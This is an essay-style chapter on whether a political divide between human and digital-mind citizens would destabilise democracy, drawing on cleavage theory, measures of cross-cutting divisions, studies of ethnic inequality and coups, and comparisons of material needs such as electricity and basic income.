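# Would a Divide Between Human and Digital Voters Destabilise Democracy?

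## Digital citizens and the theory of political cleavages

Writers on democracy have argued since the eighteenth century that a country is safer when its social divisions cut across one another than when they coincide. If people who disagree about religion often agree about taxes, opponents on one issue may be allies on the next. Digital minds would add an unusually sharp division. If they could vote, politics might become a fixed contest between them and humans, or both groups might be found on each side of most arguments, much as men and women are.

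A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have interests of its own. It could be an AI system or an emulation of a human brain. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an emulation as a computer-based system that mirrors the brain's causal structure to some chosen level of detail. Human emulations may be decades away, if they ever come. Researchers have only recently begun to simulate, imperfectly, the brain of a nematode, which has 302 neurons. AI systems already exist, and people disagree about whether any of them has interests. Both kinds of digital mind would be easy to copy, which would complicate counting votes.

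No digital mind can vote today. *AI and Political Theory* (2026), a survey chapter, still describes AI rights as a "contested possibility", and Lebrun, in *The Artificial Voter*, asks under what conditions AI should have voting power at all. In this section, "digital citizens" are digital minds that a hypothetical country has admitted to full political membership, including the vote. The analysis does not depend on whether the country was right to admit them. The theory of political cleavages comes from human societies, and there is no mixed electorate to observe, so every application of the theory to digital citizens is extrapolation.

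The country would still need a rule for deciding which digital minds qualify. In *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2022) argue that the two standard principles of democratic membership are both incomplete. One gives a say in a decision to everyone it affects, and the other to everyone subject to it. Only an agent can be subject to law. On a thin reading, being a legal person is enough, but a fuller reading also requires the ability to comply with the law and to recognise its authority as legitimate. Being affected in the relevant sense requires being what they call a patient, a being capable of sentience or consciousness. They conclude that a plausible account needs both agency and patiency, and they doubt that AI will ever meet both conditions. A country that applied the fuller test would admit only digital citizens able to treat a law as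 binding even when they dislike it, an ability that will matter when they lose elections.

### What makes a division a cleavage

Political scientists use the word cleavage for a lasting social division whose sides have a shared identity and are politically organised. Left-handed people do not form one side of a cleavage, because they share a trait and even a few grievances but have no party. The usual definition comes from Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair in 1990. As *How does the education cleavage stack up against classic cleavages* (Hooghe and Marks, 2024) summarises it, a cleavage has a basis in social structure, a set of values and beliefs that gives people "a sense of identity", and an organisational element, such as a party or a union. *Cleavages, social and political* (Bartolini, 2011) attributes the persistence of cleavages to the close connection between people's social position,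 beliefs and behaviour.

A division can have only one or two of these elements. Kriesi (2010) notes that Bartolini would use other names for such cases, such as "corporate divide", and that a structural division becomes a cleavage when a political actor gives organised expression to previously scattered beliefs and experiences. *Cleavage Formation*, in the Cambridge Elements series, treats collective identity as the link between social structure and political action. The structural element would be present from the start, since digital citizens run on hardware and humans do not. It is uncertain whether the other two would develop, so the human/digital divide might never become a cleavage.

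If the divide between human and digital voters did become a political cleavage, we would next need to know how it overlapped with other cleavages. For example, a town of 100 people might have two ethnic groups, 60 Northerners and 40 Southerners, and two income groups, 60 poor and 40 rich.

| | Cross-cutting | Reinforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Northerners | 36 | 60 |
| Rich Northerners | 24 | 0 |
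| Poor Southerners | 24 | 0 |
| Rich Southerners | 16 | 40 |

The group sizes are the same in both columns. In the first, the two cleavages are cross-cutting because each ethnic group has the same proportion of rich and poor. A poor Southerner who loses a vote about language can join 36 poor Northerners in the next vote about rents. In the second, the cleavages are reinforcing because the same people oppose each other on both, so a quarrel over rents is also a quarrel between Northerners and Southerners.

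### From Madison to Dahl

James Madison gave an early version of the argument in *Federalist No. 10* (1787). He thought a large republic would contain so many interests that a majority would seldom share a motive for oppressing everyone else. Madison's argument depended on the number of factions, whereas the German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *Soziologie* (1908), looked at the individual who belongs to several groups at once. Lewis Coser built on Simmel in 1956, arguing that when conflicts cut across one another, people commit only part of themselves to any one of them.

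Seymour Martin Lipset applied this to the survival of democracies in *Political Man* (1960), and in 1967 he and Stein Rokkan traced cleavages to large upheavals that rearrange how people live and work. Marks et al. (2021), in *Cleavage Theory*, count three: the building of national states from the sixteenth century, the rise of Protestantism in northern Europe, and the industrial revolution. Parties formed along the resulting lines and stayed there, which is why Lipset and Rokkan described the European party systems of the 1960s as frozen. An economy full of digital workers would plausibly be an upheaval of that size. If the old pattern held, whoever first organised the digital vote could set the lines of conflict for decades.

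There is some reason to doubt that the classic theory would hold for digital citizens. Hooghe and Marks point out that it expects parties to grow out of clearly demarcated groups with explicit identities, and out of existing organisations, and that both are now unlikely. But few groups are as clearly separated as citizens with brains and citizens who run in data centres. In that respect, at least, a human/digital cleavage would resemble the old cleavages more than the looser divisions of recent decades.

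Robert Dahl turned the idea into an account of who holds power. In *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of the city of New Haven, he found plenty of inequality, but little of it was cumulative, since people with a lot of one political resource, such as money, often had little of another. Ten years later he stated the condition most relevant to digital voters: conflict is more likely to stay moderate when no ethnic, religious or regional subculture is "indefinitely" denied the opportunity to take part in government (quoted in Gordon, Landa and Le Bihan, *Crosscutting Cleavages and Political Conflict*, 2015).

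### Why cross-cutting should calm politics

Two explanations run through this literature, often tangled together, and Gordon and colleagues separate them.

The older mechanism concerns individuals. People whose church, union and neighbours all lean the same way mostly hear one side, while people with friends in both camps hear both and stand to lose something whichever side wins. Lipset claimed that people under such cross-pressure "have an interest in reducing the intensity of political conflict". The mechanism depends on contact between the groups. If rich humans and rich digital citizens had the same tax bill but never worked, argued or organised together, income would cut across the human/digital divide, but nobody would feel any cross-pressure.

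The other explanation concerns which coalitions can win, and it works even if nobody softens. *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller, 1992) illustrates it with three voters and abstract issues, replaced here by an airport and a tax cut. Ann wants both. Ben wants the tax cut, but cares more about stopping the airport. Cat wants the airport, but cares more about stopping the tax cut. Taken one at a time, each proposal passes by two votes to one. Offered as a package, "both" loses to "neither", because Ben and Cat would each give up the proposal they want in order to stop the one they oppose. But "neither" is not stable, because it loses to "airport only", which Ann and Cat prefer, and "airport only" loses to "both", which Ann and Ben prefer.

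Majority preference here runs in a circle, and the circle protects losers. Miller defines a permanent loser as a voter on the losing side of every possible pairing of alternatives. If such a voter existed, the majority's ranking would simply be that voter's ranking turned upside down. One person's ranking contains no circles, so the majority's would contain none either. Wherever there is a circle, then, there is no permanent loser. (The reverse fails: there are electorates with neither a circle nor a permanent loser.)

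Social choice theorists, who study how votes add up to collective decisions, regard these circles as instability. Yet Miller (1983) argues in *Pluralism and Social Choice* that the preference patterns that produce them are essentially the ones that pluralists such as Dahl credit with keeping democracies stable. Both views can be right if they concern different kinds of stability. In *Metapreferences and reasons for stability*, Grofman and Uhlaner distinguish six kinds, one of which is a general willingness to accept the "rules of the game". They read Miller as suggesting that instability of another kind implies this willingness, because people put up with losing when the result may not last.

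In a mixed electorate, the second mechanism requires less than the first, because a digital citizen could be unmoved by human company and still be a useful ally on a budget vote.

Neither mechanism is guaranteed to work. Gordon and colleagues test the second by placing three equal factions at the corners of a square with sides one unit long, whose two dimensions represent two policy questions. The two nearest factions join up and set policy halfway between them. When B and C share the corner opposite A, policy lands on their corner, 1.41 units from A. If C moves to a third corner, where it agrees with A on one question and B on the other, it can pair with either, and the faction left out is only 1.12 units from policy. This supports the tradition, but the result depends on disagreement being all or nothing. When factions can differ by degree, a faction can come to agree with a rival on one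 question and still end up further from policy, 3.54 units away instead of 2.92, if its view on the other question has become more extreme.

Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1972 that a second division helps only if it matters politically. Dahl had argued in 1966 that conciliation fails if people feel every division with equal intensity. American history before the Civil War illustrates the danger. In the 1830s the main national quarrels were economic, over tariffs and a national bank, and the Whig party held both supporters and opponents of slavery. Southern Whigs could side with their own party on economics and with the Democrats on slavery. By 1853–54 slavery had displaced economics as the main dimension of conflict, even though no one had to change their opinion about tariffs. The Whigs collapsed, the antislavery Republicans replaced them, and the war began in 1861. In a mixed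 electorate, the obvious issue that could displace the others is the standing of digital citizens themselves. A serious proposal to take away their vote could override every alliance over housing or tax.

### When politics becomes zero-sum

A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains, the other loses. Dividing a fixed pot of money is zero-sum, but most of politics isn't, because a bridge or a vaccine can leave both sides better off. For votes, we only need to look at how each side ranks the outcomes. Politics is zero-sum between two blocs if, for any two outcomes, each bloc prefers the one that the other likes less. Miller describes this case in an electorate split into two unequal blocs, where everyone in a bloc has identical preferences and the two blocs' preferences are directly opposed. Each member of the larger bloc is then a permanent winner and each member of the smaller bloc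 a permanent loser. The losers have nothing to trade, because any outcome they would prefer is one the winners would like less.

A minority can lose the chance to bargain its way to a majority before a country reaches that extreme. The same paper gives formulas for two yes-or-no issues, assuming that a voter's view on one doesn't depend on how the other turns out. Suppose that 60% of voters take the majority side on each issue. If the issues are unrelated, 36% are on the majority side of both, 16% are on the minority side of both, and 48% are cross-pressured, on the majority side of one and the minority side of the other. The 16% can win as Ben and Cat did, by recruiting enough of the cross-pressured voters. If the issues line up completely, the split is 60 to 40 and no one is cross-pressured. But the bargain already fails when 50% are on the majority side of both, 30% are on the minority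 side of both and 20% are cross-pressured, because the last two groups together are no longer a majority.

A human/digital divide would be fully reinforcing only if interests, needs and identity all split along it. Needs are what a citizen must have to keep going, such as food, housing and medicine for a human, or electricity and computing hardware for a digital citizen. Interests are broader and include whatever a citizen stands to gain or lose from policy, for example as a worker or an owner. Identity is whom a citizen counts as "us". If any of the three does not follow the divide, some voters are left between the two sides. Farmers and city-dwellers have opposed interests in the price of grain, but they bargain over it where they think of themselves as one people. Two groups can also dislike each other strongly yet both be split on particular bills, with half of each wanting lower taxes.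 Different needs conflict only when they draw on the same resources, as when a hospital and a data centre compete for the same budget, land or power grid.

### The order of the assessment

We first examine how closely the human/digital line would coincide with divisions of income, region, occupation and belief, and whether the record of existing countries supports the claim that such overlap endangers democracy. We then turn to material needs, because conflicts over them are the hardest to resolve by argument. This lets us estimate whether digital citizens would vote as one bloc and how much hostility would develop between them and humans, and we check that forecast against earlier extensions of the vote. We consider the size of each group only after this, because size decides elections only if a group votes together, and because the number of voters is itself a political question when voters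 can be copied. We then ask whether election results would reflect anything more than the size of each group, and whether the losing side would have reason to accept defeat. Finally, we discuss remedies, including guaranteed shares of power, electoral rules that reward candidates for winning support from both groups, and AI systems with varied political dispositions. The choice among them depends on which problems we find.

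## Measuring how far divisions overlap, and the evidence that overlap endangers democracy

Few real societies are as neatly arranged as the two versions of the town of Northerners and Southerners. Most divisions partly coincide and partly cross, and the human/digital divide probably would too. Political scientists have devised measures of how far two divisions overlap. With these measures and surveys from many countries, researchers can test whether overlap leads to civil wars and failed democracies, which the classic writers lacked the data to do.

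### Two ways to count overlap

Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed the older measure in *The Analysis of Political Cleavages* (1970). It is the share of all possible pairs of citizens who belong to the same group on one division but to different groups on the other. A rich Northerner and a poor Northerner count, because they share a region but not an income group. Pairs who share both, such as two rich Northerners, or neither, such as a rich Northerner and a poor Southerner, don't count.

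Suppose an electorate has 600 human and 400 digital citizens, and they vote on a cap on the electricity that data centres may use.

| | For the cap | Against the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 540 | 60 |
| Digital citizens | 40 | 360 |

A thousand citizens make 499,500 pairs. In 46,800 of them, the two citizens are of the same kind but disagree about the cap (540 × 60 plus 40 × 360). In another 43,200, one is human and the other digital, but they agree (540 × 40 plus 60 × 360). These pairs make up 18% of the total. If each kind had split evenly over the cap, 300 to 300 and 200 to 200, the figure would be 50%.

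Selway (2011), in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, points out that Rae and Taylor's measure depends on the number and size of the groups as well as the overlap between the divisions. If two equal ethnic groups each divide evenly between two religions, the measure is 0.5. If one ethnic group has 90% of the population, and 90% of each group follow the same religion, it falls to 0.30, even though knowing someone's ethnicity doesn't help predict their religion in either case. Selway therefore proposed an index that equals 1 in both cases. When he computed both measures for language and religion across countries, the correlation between them was only 0.32, so the choice of measure matters in practice.

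Selway's index is about prediction. If knowing that a citizen is digital doesn't help you guess their view of the cap, the index is 1. If it tells you their view for certain, the index is 0. The formula is

index = 1 − V, where V = √(χ² / (n × m))

V is Cramér's V, a standard measure of association between two sets of categories. Here n is the number of citizens, and m is one less than the number of groups in whichever division has fewer, so m is 1 when there are two kinds of citizen and two sides to the question. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the actual table departs from the one we would expect if the two divisions were unrelated.

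In the vote on the cap, 580 of the 1,000 citizens are in favour. If kind made no difference, 58% of the 600 humans, or 348 people, would be in favour. The actual number is 540, which is 192 more. Because the table has only two rows and two columns, every other cell also differs from its expected value by 192. We square 192, divide the result by each cell's expected value (348, 252, 232 and 168) and add the four answers, which gives a χ² of about 630.5. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a V of 0.79, so the index is 0.21.

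The index is 1 whenever humans and digital citizens divide in the same proportions, whether 50% of each group supports the cap or 90% does.

Selway's real example is the languages and religions of 1,088 Swiss respondents to the 1996 World Values Survey. German speakers lean slightly towards Protestantism and French speakers towards Catholicism, but both groups have plenty of each. If language and religion were unrelated, about 76 of the 188 Italian speakers would be Protestant, but only one was. Mostly because of them, Switzerland scores 0.704, close to the world average of 0.72. Israel has the lowest score, 0.05, since its Arabic speakers are overwhelmingly Muslim and its Hebrew speakers almost all Jewish. The vote on the electricity cap would score much closer to Israel than to Switzerland, although people can change their minds about a cap more easily than they can change their first language.

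### What the index depends on

The index measures how far two divisions overlap, so its value depends on which issue we pair with the human/digital divide. Suppose the same electorate also votes on where to build an airport and whether to raise inheritance tax.

| Issue | Humans, for and against | Digital citizens, for and against | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site of an airport | 300 / 300 | 200 / 200 | 1.00 |
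| Higher inheritance tax | 360 / 240 | 160 / 240 | 0.80 |
| Cap on data-centre electricity | 540 / 60 | 40 / 360 | 0.21 |

The index ignores how much voters care about each division, so the average can mislead. The average of the three is 0.67, which looks fairly healthy, but if most citizens choose their party by its position on electricity and hardly think about airports, 0.21 is the better guide to their politics. Selway acknowledges that he treats all divisions as equally important, and suggests that researchers could weight them, for example with surveys of which identities matter to people or counts of newspaper coverage. For a mixed electorate, the simplest remedy would be to ask citizens which issues would make them switch parties and give those issues more weight. The weights would need updating, since a division can become more important as the groups grow or shrink.

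A high index can also hide a small group with a great deal at stake. Suppose a bill would let hosting companies delete digital minds that have been inactive for ten years. All 600 humans and 360 of the 400 digital citizens support it. The other 40 oppose it because they plan to be inactive for longer. Every opponent is digital, yet the index is 0.75, higher than Switzerland's score for language and religion. Rae and Taylor's measure, at 0.46, is no more alarming. Both numbers describe the whole electorate, 96% of which supports the bill.

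Emulated humans raise a different problem, because someone has to decide which group they belong to. Suppose 100 of the 400 digital citizens are emulations of human brains and the other 300 are AI systems. Biological humans support the electricity cap by nine to one, and AI systems oppose it by nine to one. The emulations could vote either way, since they have human memories and values but also need the electricity. We could classify voters by hardware, which puts the emulations with the AI systems, or by origin, which puts them with the biological humans.

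| | Line drawn by hardware | Line drawn by origin |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations vote like biological humans | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Emulations vote like AI systems | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The votes in each row are identical, and only the sorting differs. A researcher who waited for the result and then grouped the emulations with whichever side they had voted with would find a deep divide both times. Researchers should therefore choose the line before looking at the votes, or report the index for both lines.

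Even then, an emulation may think of itself as both human and digital. Selway's index assumes that each person belongs to exactly one group on each division, and he notes that people who belong to several groups probably feel more conflicting loyalties. Forcing emulations into a single group could make the divide look sharper than it is. The index also treats all groups as equally distant, though an emulation of a retired bus driver may have more in common with living bus drivers than with a system that has never had a body. And because it compares only two divisions at a time, it can't show directly whether kind, income and religion all line up.

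### Evidence from civil wars

Much of the research on overlapping divisions is about civil war. Large statistical studies had found that economic inequality didn't make civil war more likely, which surprised people who had read about the causes of particular wars. Østby (2008), in *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict*, argued that these studies usually measured inequality between individuals and neglected inequality between groups, which researchers call horizontal inequality. If half of every ethnic group is poor, the poor have no other ethnic group to blame, but if one group contains all the poor, its members share a grievance and already have a community in which to discuss it.

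Gubler and Selway (2012), in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, combined this idea with the older theory of cross-cutting cleavages, using data from over 100 countries. They consider a rebel leader who wants an ethnic group to fight. In a highly cross-cutting society, potential fighters are less likely to identify with the nationalist cause, because they have other loyalties. The leader also has less social control, since a man who works and worships among outsiders is harder to shame into joining, and news and appeals spread less easily within the group. Selway had argued in *Cross-cuttingness, cleavage structures and civil war onset* (2011) that earlier research was inconclusive because it studied one division at a time.

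Not all of these obstacles would apply to digital citizens. Human groups scattered across a country find it harder to organise, but a digital group spread over fifty data centres could hold a meeting in a second. Finding digital citizens in every region would therefore be less reassuring than Gubler and Selway's theory would suggest for an ethnic group. Workplaces or religious congregations shared with humans would be more reassuring, because they create loyalties outside the group.

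Cross-cutting divisions might also replace one conflict with another. Siroky and Hechter, in *Ethnicity, class, and civil war*, ask why some countries have ethnic conflict and others class conflict, when everyone belongs to both an ethnic group and a class. If rich humans and rich digital citizens united against the poor of both kinds, their country would have overcome the human/digital divide, but it might not be peaceful.

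Civil wars provide only indirect evidence about democracy. Wars need many fighters and a lot of money, while most democracies that fail are ended by a coup, either by soldiers or by an elected leader who seizes extra powers. In Nepal, a Maoist insurgency lasted from 1996 to 2006 and drew on the grievances of excluded ethnic groups, but King Gyanendra dismissed the elected government in 2002. In Peru, President Fujimori shut down democracy in 1992 during a war with the Shining Path guerrillas.

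Some scholars think that inequality inside an ethnic group makes civil war more likely, because the group's rich can pay for weapons and its poor will fight for low wages. A coup requires neither their money nor their fighters, so the same inequality might help democracy survive.

### Evidence from democratic breakdowns

Houle (2015), in *Ethnic Inequality and the Dismantling of Democracy*, tested whether overlap endangers democracy. In his theory, people planning a coup know they will depend on their own ethnic group for support once in power, so they must adopt policies that the group likes. If its members have similar incomes, they want similar policies, and the plotters get roughly what they wanted. If the group contains both landowners and labourers, a landowner who seizes power has to give the labourers some of what they want, which makes the coup less worth the risk. Houle also expected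 people to feel more loyal to their ethnic group when its members live alike and outsiders live differently.

He assembled data on 241 ethnic groups in 71 democracies between 1960 and 2007, with more than 5,200 observations of one group in one year. He measured inequality between groups as the squared logarithm of a group's average income divided by the country's average, so it grows as the group becomes either richer or poorer than the rest. He measured inequality within each group by its Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. In poorer countries, where many people earn little cash, he used possessions instead of income. With one set of surveys, he scored households from 0 to 6, giving a point each for a refrigerator, a television, a radio, electricity, a bicycle and a car.

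The results supported the theory. For groups with little internal inequality (the 10th percentile), raising inequality between groups from its average to one standard deviation above it increased the estimated chance that a group would bring down democracy in a given year from 0.044% to 0.66%. For groups with high internal inequality (the 90th percentile), the same change lowered the estimated chance from 0.106% to 0.027%. The harmful effect was no longer statistically significant once the Gini coefficient within a group reached about 0.37. Houle found the same pattern when he compared whole countries, with a cut-off of about 0.35.

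When Houle left inequality within groups out of the analysis, inequality between groups had no detectable effect on democratic breakdowns. A country with one rich group and one poor group can be in no special danger, as long as each group has rich and poor members of its own. Selway similarly found that ethnic diversity had no significant effect on economic growth in countries where ethnicity and religion cut across each other.

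In a mixed electorate, this makes the distribution of income among digital citizens as important as the gap between them and humans. Suppose that human incomes have a Gini coefficient of 0.40, while those of digital citizens have a coefficient of 0.10 because most are copies of a few AI systems that do the same work for the same pay. Houle's figure for a country is an average weighted by group size, so with 600 humans and 400 digital citizens it would be 0.28. That is well inside the range where gaps between groups are dangerous. If incomes were as unequal among digital citizens as among humans, the figure would be 0.40. The cut-off comes from surveys of human incomes and household goods, so it can't be applied precisely, but it suggests that equality among digital citizens could make the human/digital divide worse.

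Houle also found, from the control variables, that rich groups were more likely than poor ones to start a breakdown, and that groups with no share in government were less likely to start one than groups already in it. A coup usually requires some access to power, and Houle notes that a dominant group may stage one because it expects to lose an election. If that pattern held between humans and digital citizens, the more likely danger in the early years would be a human government cancelling an election it expected digital citizens to win.

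The country-level analysis rests on only 39 democratic collapses, and some of those had little to do with ethnicity. Fujimori's coup, for example, had the support of most of Peru's poor, including indigenous people. Most of Houle's surveys date from after 1980, so he had to assume that the inequality they record was already there in the 1960s. He describes ethnic inequality as an underlying condition rather than a trigger. Since it barely changes from year to year, it can't explain why a democracy fell in one year and not in the year before.

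More recent research supports this. *Diversity, inequality and democratic decline* (2026), a review of comparative studies, concludes that neither ethnic diversity nor economic inequality is robustly harmful to democracy by itself, but that inequality between ethnic groups is especially destabilising. Panzano, in a doctoral dissertation, finds that growing inequality between ethnic groups makes countries more likely to start becoming autocratic and to reach autocracy quickly, especially when several kinds of inequality overlap. The danger is also greater when the opposition is divided.

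### Experiments on cross-cutting ties

Comparisons between countries can't easily show that cross-cutting ties keep people calm, because countries with many such ties may differ from others in many other ways. Researchers can't change a country's social structure to test its effect, but they can change what voters know about a candidate.

Dunning and Harrison (2010), in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting*, studied Mali, which has many ethnic groups, but whose parties don't form along ethnic lines and where a person's ethnicity is a poor guide to their vote. They suspected that the reason was *cousinage*, a custom that treats people with certain surnames as joking cousins, who may tease each other and expect favours even if they have never met. These ties often connect people from different ethnic groups. Dunning and Harrison randomly varied the ethnicity and cousinage ties of hypothetical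 candidates, and found that cousinage reduced ethnic voting.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between countries, but it concerns opinions of imaginary candidates, which are far removed from the collapse of a democracy. Mali's democracy fell to a coup in 2012, two years after the study appeared, so cross-cutting ties can keep ethnicity out of elections without preventing a military coup.

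Not every cross-cutting tie works as well as cousinage. Robertson and Pop-Eleches (2011) ran survey experiments in Kyrgyzstan, and argue in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict* that cross-cutting cleavages aren't enough to produce cooperation by themselves, because much depends on how the divisions are arranged. Under cousinage, people know they are supposed to joke with their cousins and help them, but two strangers in the same tax bracket have no such expectations of each other.

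The nearest equivalent among digital citizens might be family. An emulation of someone's grandmother would still have grandchildren, and they would presumably stay in touch. An AI system would have no relatives of that kind, so its ties to humans would have to come from work, friendship or shared causes. Those ties might be just as strong, but the Malian experiment gives no particular reason to expect it.

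### Divided democracies that have lasted

Several democracies have survived with divisions that line up closely. The Netherlands had separate Catholic, Protestant and secular parties, schools and unions for decades, and power-sharing among its leaders helped its democracy last. Language and religion line up more closely in Israel than in any other country in Selway's data, yet Israel has held competitive elections since 1949. Houle had to leave out Israel and seven other ethnically diverse democracies for lack of data, so Israel counts neither for nor against his result.

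Canada is harder for the theory to explain. Houle ranks it as the most ethnically unequal Western democracy in his data, because indigenous Canadians are poorer than others and French speakers were long poorer than English speakers. In Quebec in 1961, English speakers' average income was 49% higher than French speakers'. There was also little inequality among French speakers, and this combination is the most dangerous one according to Houle's theory. In 1970 the Quebec Liberation Front kidnapped two officials and killed one of them, and the federal government sent in troops and suspended civil liberties. But democracy survived, and the dispute over Quebec continued mostly through elections and referendums.

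South Africa is also near the top of Houle's ranking, and its democracy has lasted since 1994. In 2011, the average white household had six times the income of the average black household. This case fits the theory better, because inequality among black South Africans is above the average for groups in Houle's data, so black voters have economic interests that divide them as well as some that unite them.

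The theory is about probabilities, so these surviving democracies don't refute it. Houle estimated that a group with little internal inequality and an income gap one standard deviation above the average had less than a 1% chance of bringing down democracy in a given year, though groups with wider gaps had a higher chance. Western democracies were also less likely to break down than others, whatever their ethnic structure. The surviving democracies do show that democracy can last for generations despite overlap, so a low index in a mixed electorate would be a warning but far from a prediction of collapse.

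A different objection is that diversity does no harm. In *Does Diversity Hurt Democracy?* (2004), M. Steven Fish and Robin Brooks found little support for the common belief that diverse countries make worse democracies. Houle agrees that most quantitative studies find no link between the mere existence of ethnic divisions and democratic breakdown. These findings weaken the argument that having both human and digital voters would be enough to endanger a democracy. They don't weaken the argument about overlap, because counting groups doesn't measure how much the groups differ. A count would rank a country with ten ethnic groups that have similar incomes and beliefs as more divided than a country with two groups that differ in everything.

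### Which comes first

Overlap could be correlated with democratic failure without causing it. Leipziger (2023), in *Does Democracy Reduce Ethnic Inequality?*, argues that democracy narrows the gaps between ethnic groups because previously excluded people can organise and demand fairer policies. The effect is largest where the old regime was most unequal. If he is right, long-lived democracies will tend to have smaller ethnic gaps partly because they have lasted, and a researcher who saw only the correlation might conclude that small gaps had made them last.

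Houle responds to the problem of reverse causation by pointing out that inequality changes slowly, so a few years of democracy are unlikely to have altered it much. He also takes the age of each democracy into account. This is a reasonable answer to reverse causation in the short run, but it is weaker against causes from the distant past. For example, a colonial government that favoured one ethnic group in both the schools and the army could have left behind an ethnic income gap and an officer corps inclined to coups, and then the gap might not be what caused the coups.

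The influence probably runs in both directions. In his dissertation, Leipziger finds that ethnic inequality destabilises democracy and that becoming democratic can reduce ethnic inequality in the most unequal countries. Panzano describes a spiral in which a country that grows more autocratic treats its ethnic groups worse, and their grievances then push it further towards autocracy. Digital citizens might start out with a very low index on most economic questions, because they would arrive with no property, and then use their votes to improve their position until the divide was less sharp. Or a human government might respond to early conflict by restricting them, which would sharpen the divide.

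Politicians can also create overlap by choosing which divisions to emphasise. *The Structure of Ethnic Inequality and Ethnic Voting* (Houle, Kenny and Park, 2019) argues that overlapping ethnic and class divisions make it easier for politicians to mobilise voters by ethnicity. A politician who can win votes by talking about ethnicity then has a reason to turn other disputes into ethnic ones. If a party told human voters that every argument about electricity, wages or housing was really about machines, some would start to vote on that basis. An index measured after the campaign would be lower because of it, even though nobody's needs had changed.

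Institutions affect which of these strategies work. Kanchan Chandra's *Ethnic Parties and Democratic Stability* (2005) uses India to dispute the usual prediction that ethnic parties will outbid one another with ever more extreme appeals until democracy breaks down. The prediction assumes that each voter has a single ethnic identity. Indian voters have several, including caste, language and religion, and the Indian state officially recognises more than one of them. A party that has won all the support it can through one identity can seek more through another, which means toning down its original appeal. Chandra concludes that the danger comes from institutions that confine ethnic politics to a single dimension.

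By that argument, an official register that classified voters only as "human" or "digital" would be a mistake, especially if public money or seats in parliament depended on the classification. Parties would have strong reason to organise around that one official identity. If the state also recognised regions, occupations and religious communities, and let digital citizens belong to them on the same terms as humans, parties could seek majorities based on those groups instead.

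## Comparing the material needs of human and digital citizens

Human and digital citizens would compete for specific resources, such as a power line, a river or a pension budget, so we list their needs one by one. For each need, we ask which resource meets it, the minimum each group requires, and how one group getting more affects the other. We call the needs opposed if the other group gets less, shared if it also gains, and unrelated if nothing changes for it. The entries for digital citizens below are conjecture based on how computers run today.

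| | Humans | Digital citizens | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Heating, cooking, work | Running at all | Opposed when supply is short |
| Computing hardware | Phones, offices, hospitals | Somewhere to exist | Opposed when chips are scarce |
| Land | Homes, farms, parks | Data centres and power plants | Opposed near the site |
| Water | Drinking, washing, crops | Cooling, in many data centres | Opposed in dry regions |
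| Health care | Treatment and nursing | Repairs and backups | Unrelated, apart from the public budget |
| Pensions | Income after retirement | Running costs once newer minds take the work | Unrelated, apart from the public budget |
| Clean air | Breathing | None | Opposed if the electricity comes from burning fuel |
| Wages | Food and rent | Hardware and electricity | Opposed in jobs that both can do |
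| Property | Secure ownership | Secure ownership, including of their own code | Shared, except over who owns what |
| Law on copying and deletion | Limits on new claimants | Survival and the freedom to reproduce | Partly opposed |

Circumstances can move a need from one category to another. Digital citizens don't breathe, so they would have no conflict with humans over air if wind or nuclear plants powered their data centres. But Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Black-led groups in Memphis have fought pollution around a data centre belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Human health care is unrelated to digital citizens' needs unless a government has to choose between funding nurses and funding backups.

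Laws on copying and deleting digital minds would have no close human equivalent. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that pirating a digital mind could amount to kidnapping. There would also be commercial pressure to erase older minds and give their hardware to newer ones that earn more. Humans would lose little by banning such deletions, beyond the cost of storage. Copying is more contentious, because every copy might claim public money. But copies would also compete with existing digital citizens for jobs and payments, so a limit on copying could win votes from both humans and digital citizens.

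### Could digital citizens live more cheaply?

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that many digital minds would probably need less income than humans for the same standard of living. They expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than supporting a brain and body. Houses and cars also cost more than their virtual equivalents, and a digital mind need not suffer from disease, ageing or bad weather.

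The same resources might do far more for digital citizens than for human ones. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life, which they call a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. A country would face this problem even if it didn't aim to maximise total happiness, as long as it counted digital citizens as equals and gave aid without discrimination.

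There is little evidence for the premise about costs. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for Arb Research, notes that Shulman and Bostrom barely argue for it and cite no source. We can't settle the matter from present-day hardware, because nobody knows how many chips a digital citizen would need or how many citizens could share one. A human body runs on about 100 watts of food energy, while a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can draw 700 watts. But an American uses roughly 9,000 watts when heating, transport and industry are included.

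Digital citizens might also want far more resources than they need to survive, even if survival is cheap. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a digital mind could buy more hardware to think faster, and so fit more experience into each year. It needs only the minimum speed at which it can function, so any extra speed is an interest rather than a need. A government that treated both as needs would have no obvious point at which to stop paying.

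### A basic income for both groups

A universal basic income is a regular payment to every citizen, often proposed as a remedy if AI takes over human jobs. Shulman and Bostrom warn that large numbers of digital recipients could quickly exhaust its funding, though they give no figures.

Suppose a government can spend $4 trillion a year. Divided among 330 million humans, roughly the population of the United States, that is about $12,100 each. If 3.3 billion digital citizens join on equal terms, everyone gets about $1,100. Suppose also that a human needs $12,100 a year to live and a digital citizen needs 1/120 as much, or about $101. The $1,100 payment would then support a human for 33 days and a digital citizen for almost eleven years.

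Equal treatment doesn't require equal payments, though. According to the same critique, many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people consider this unfair. A government could likewise pay each citizen in proportion to their living costs.

| Rule | Digital recipients | Each human | Each digital citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 0 | $12,100 | – |
| Equal payments | 3.3 billion | $1,100 | $1,100 |
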